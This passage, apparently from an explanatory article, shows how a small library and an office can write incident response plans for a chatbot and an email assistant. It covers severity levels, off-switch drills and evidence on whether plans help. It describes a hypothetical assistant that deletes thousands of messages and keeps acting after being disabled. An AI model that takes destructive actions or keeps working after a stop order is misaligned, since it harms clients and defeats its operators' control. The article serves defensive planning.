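| 1, low | Minor errors with limited harm, such as occasional wrong recommendations | The AI incident team and the system's owner | The system affects people's livelihood, becomes less accurate or may need retiring |
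| 2, medium | Frequent errors, or periodic gaps in human oversight | The incident team and the chief information officer | The system fails, or affects critical areas such as health care or employment |
| 3, high | Privacy violations, bias, harmful recommendations | A wide group that includes executives, public relations and elected officials | Nothing, as this is the highest level |

At the lowest level, the team only has to tell the chief information officer, the head of information security and a departmental representative, or whoever does those jobs. It treats the incident as routine and doesn't need to meet. Residents and outside organisations can report incidents at any level by email, so a library using the template would have its reporting channel.

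These levels apply to incidents, not systems. If the office's assistant emailed clients' bank details to a stranger, that would be a level 3 incident, however modest the assistant's purpose. The levels can be hard to apply. A low-level incident must not affect any area of livelihood, and the template counts recreation as one, so a wasted trip to the library on a Sunday might be medium, which would require the team lead to call a meeting.

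The template's users choose how to contain an incident by weighing the factors NIST listed in 2012, including potential damage and how long the measure will last. For the library's chatbot, the tick box is best on every factor, because it takes seconds, stops every wrong answer, destroys no evidence and interrupts a service that visitors can do without. For the office, the factors conflict because the quickest stop is not the most complete.

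The template advises users to "keep the plan simple" and to rehearse it at least once a year in a tabletop exercise, where staff talk through an invented incident. The template is ten pages long, and its recommended supplies include a notebook, printed contact details and two laptops. A margin comment allows agencies to use existing staff for the incident team. In a library with four employees, one person could be the whole team, the system's owner and the chief information officer.

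The City of San José last updated its completed version in July 2024. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), is newer and much more technical. It lists containment measures for each type of system, such as clearing a chatbot's memory or disabling an agent's tools. It recommends tabletop exercises every quarter, plus practical drills that measure response times. However, it focuses mainly on attackers, while San José's template also covers ordinary mistakes. Brennen reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents made public between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. That count ended before most organisations had a chatbot, but a library is probably still more likely to face a mistake than an attack.

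CoSAI also gives a sample division of responsibilities, in which the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries out the order, and the legal team advises. CoSAI tells organisations to adapt this, and the office should, because the assistant could delete another 3,000 messages if the manager spent ten minutes consulting a lawyer.

The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics has a better order of steps for harm that happens quickly. If a system is causing material harm, its owner should stop it if possible, then save the evidence, then grade the incident, all within an hour. Staff must also tell people within 48 hours if inaccurate personal information from an AI system affected a decision about them, a deadline San José's template lacks.

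NIST is working on its own guidance. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) describes plans for two sets of recommendations, one on attacks against AI and the other on misuse and malfunction. The second would cover made-up answers but focus particularly on national security and public safety, so it may offer a small library little help with made-up opening hours.

### One page for the library

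For the library's chatbot, the whole plan could fit on one page. Ana and Tom are invented members of staff:

1. Ana is responsible for the chatbot, and Tom is her deputy. Either may switch it off at any time without asking. A false alarm is fine.
2. The "report a wrong answer" link under each reply sends a message to both of them. Whoever is on duty reads it the same day.
3. Every Monday, Ana reads the 20 latest conversations about opening hours and ten about other subjects. The website keeps conversations for two months.
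4. If an answer could cost a visitor time or money, copy the question, the answer and the time into the incident folder. Then untick "Show chatbot" in the website settings.
5. Check the home page and the events page on a phone. If the chatbot is still on either, call the website contractor on the number below.
6. Post the prepared notice: "Our chatbot is off. Please see our opening hours page or call the front desk." Add a correction if the chatbot gave out wrong information, and leave it up for a month.
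7. Tell the library director. If the library's own web pages were right, tell the provider too.
8. Switch the chatbot on again only after finding the cause or blocking the subject, and after ten correct answers in a row to the question that went wrong. Ana or Tom decides, and records the reason.
9. Test the switch on the first Monday of each month and after any change to the website. Review this page if the chatbot gains a new tool or audience, or if the front desk stops taking calls.

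Under the assumptions used earlier for an untested switch, the monthly test keeps the chance of finding the switch broken to about 2%. The Monday reading takes most of the time. At 20 seconds a conversation, it takes ten minutes a week, or almost nine hours a year. Writing the page, testing the switch and holding two short drills might bring the total to 11 hours.

If the chatbot starts giving wrong opening hours at a random time in the week, Ana will usually find the fault, on average after three and a half days, by which time it has misled 21 people instead of 60. If one such fault occurs every two years and each misled person loses an hour, the plan saves visitors about 20 hours a year. If half the faults concern other subjects, the plan could save only about ten hours a year, slightly less than it takes to carry out. The library could then drop the Monday reading and keep the rest of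 the plan, which takes about two hours a year.

### What the email assistant needs

The office can keep the library's headings, but almost every line under them has to change, and it has to set the limits first:

| Part of the plan | Library chatbot | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | None beyond its lack of permissions | No permanent deletion; 50 moves to the bin a day; approval for attachments, new addresses and payments; a backup it cannot reach |
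| Noticing | Reports and a Monday sample | An alert to the manager's phone when the assistant reaches a limit, plus a daily look at the sent folder |
| Who may stop it | Ana or Tom | Anyone in the office, with one person on call at night |
| How to stop it | Untick a box | End the program, disable the account, revoke its sessions, then look for scheduled messages |
| Records | Stored conversations | A log and copies of outgoing mail, kept outside the mailbox |
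| Fallback | A notice | An automatic reply from the mail server, and a rota for reading the inbox |
| Whom to tell | The director, the provider, visitors through the notice | Affected clients, the vendor and, after a data breach, the data protection authority within 72 hours |
| Restarting | Ten correct answers | Old tasks cleared, then two weeks of drafting only |

The contact list should be on paper or a phone, since the office may need it when nobody can trust the mailbox. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends restoring features gradually with stronger controls. The two weeks of drafting follow that advice, since staff can see what the assistant would have sent before it is allowed to send again.

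The limits make more difference than the other lines do. With a cap on deletions and a bin it cannot empty, the assistant can no longer destroy a mailbox overnight, so the manager has time to follow the rest of the plan. Sent mail is still a weakness, because a reply to a known client with no attachment would go out without approval even if it gave the wrong deadline.

### A fifteen-minute drill

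A tabletop exercise can show that nobody knows who is in charge, but someone has to use the off switch to show that it works. The office can test it with 200 dummy messages in a test folder. A colleague tells the assistant to move them to another folder, one every five seconds, and notes the time. The rest of the staff know there will be a drill this month but not when.

Someone then records four times:

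| Event | Example time | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant moves the first dummy message | 10:00 | – |
| Someone notices | 10:06 | 6 minutes to notice |
| Someone decides to stop it | 10:09 | 3 minutes to decide |
| The assistant moves its last message | 10:14 | 5 minutes to carry out the stop |

The last line must come from the folder, not from the person who gave the order. In this example, the manager might have disabled the account at 10:10 and believed the drill was over, while the assistant kept working for another four minutes because its access token had not expired. The folder would show 168 or 169 moved messages. Like a real stop, the drill ends with checks for scheduled jobs, waiting messages and late activity.

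To practice, a colleague can send a test message through the "report a wrong answer" link and time how long Ana or Tom takes to read it. Whoever reads it can then switch the chatbot off, check both pages and post the notice. The library should not put false opening hours on its website for the drill. Tom should respond every other time because, as the deputy, he is more likely to forget the password.

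Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Plan Form* has separate spaces for when an incident occurred and when someone discovered it. An operator who fills in both for drills and real incidents can compare how long staff took to notice each. Real faults will probably take longer, since staff who know a drill is coming will be looking for it.

### Does any of this reduce harm?

No study seems to have measured whether a response plan reduces the harm from faults in ordinary AI systems. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in subject. It collects 9,705 entries from three AI incident databases and classifies the responses reported in news articles, from switching off a feature to denying responsibility. It does not check whether organisations carried out these responses or whether the responses worked, and leaves that to future research.

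Research on ordinary cyber security is older but has a similar gap. Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, selected 105 studies of what influences incident response. Procedures, playbooks and policies were among the organisational factors the studies discussed most often, but how often they are discussed doesn't show how much damage a playbook prevents.

The best-known figure comes from the insurance broker Marsh, which compared organisations' answers about their security with their insurance claims. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organisations that held regular exercises were 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. But a response plan mainly takes effect after an event has begun, so it should affect the damage more than the number of events. Organisations that rehearse may be more careful in general, or,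 as Marsh suggests, planning may encourage better security elsewhere. The comparison cannot separate these two explanations.

*Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) compares organisations before and after they adopted security controls. Incidents fell by an average of 35%, and the time to detect and respond fell by 23.5%, although one financial organisation's response was no faster. Because the organisations made several changes at once, the results do not show what effect a plan alone would have had.

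Emergency medicine has some more direct evidence. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* examines the response to a terrorist attack that happened within two months of exercises. Responders said the exercises had let them fix small, basic problems beforehand, and that this saved lives. These are the participants' own judgements about one event. According to the study, such evidence is scarce because major incidents are rare and unpredictable, so researchers can seldom connect one to a particular exercise. The *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* found that methods for scoring exercises also lack good evidence.

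For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists to rank areas of work in AI security. Incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Frameworks for controlling what agents may do ranked third for importance. These rankings are weak evidence for the value of a one-page plan in a library, because the specialists were ranking projects for the whole field and some of the team work for companies that sell related services.

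An operator can test parts of its own plan without waiting for better studies. The office can ask its assistant to move 51 dummy messages to the bin and see whether the last one stays where it was. If it does, the limit works, at least until someone changes the settings. It is much harder to test whether Ana would switch off the chatbot on a busy Monday, so an operator with only an hour to spare for a system like the assistant should spend it on the limits.
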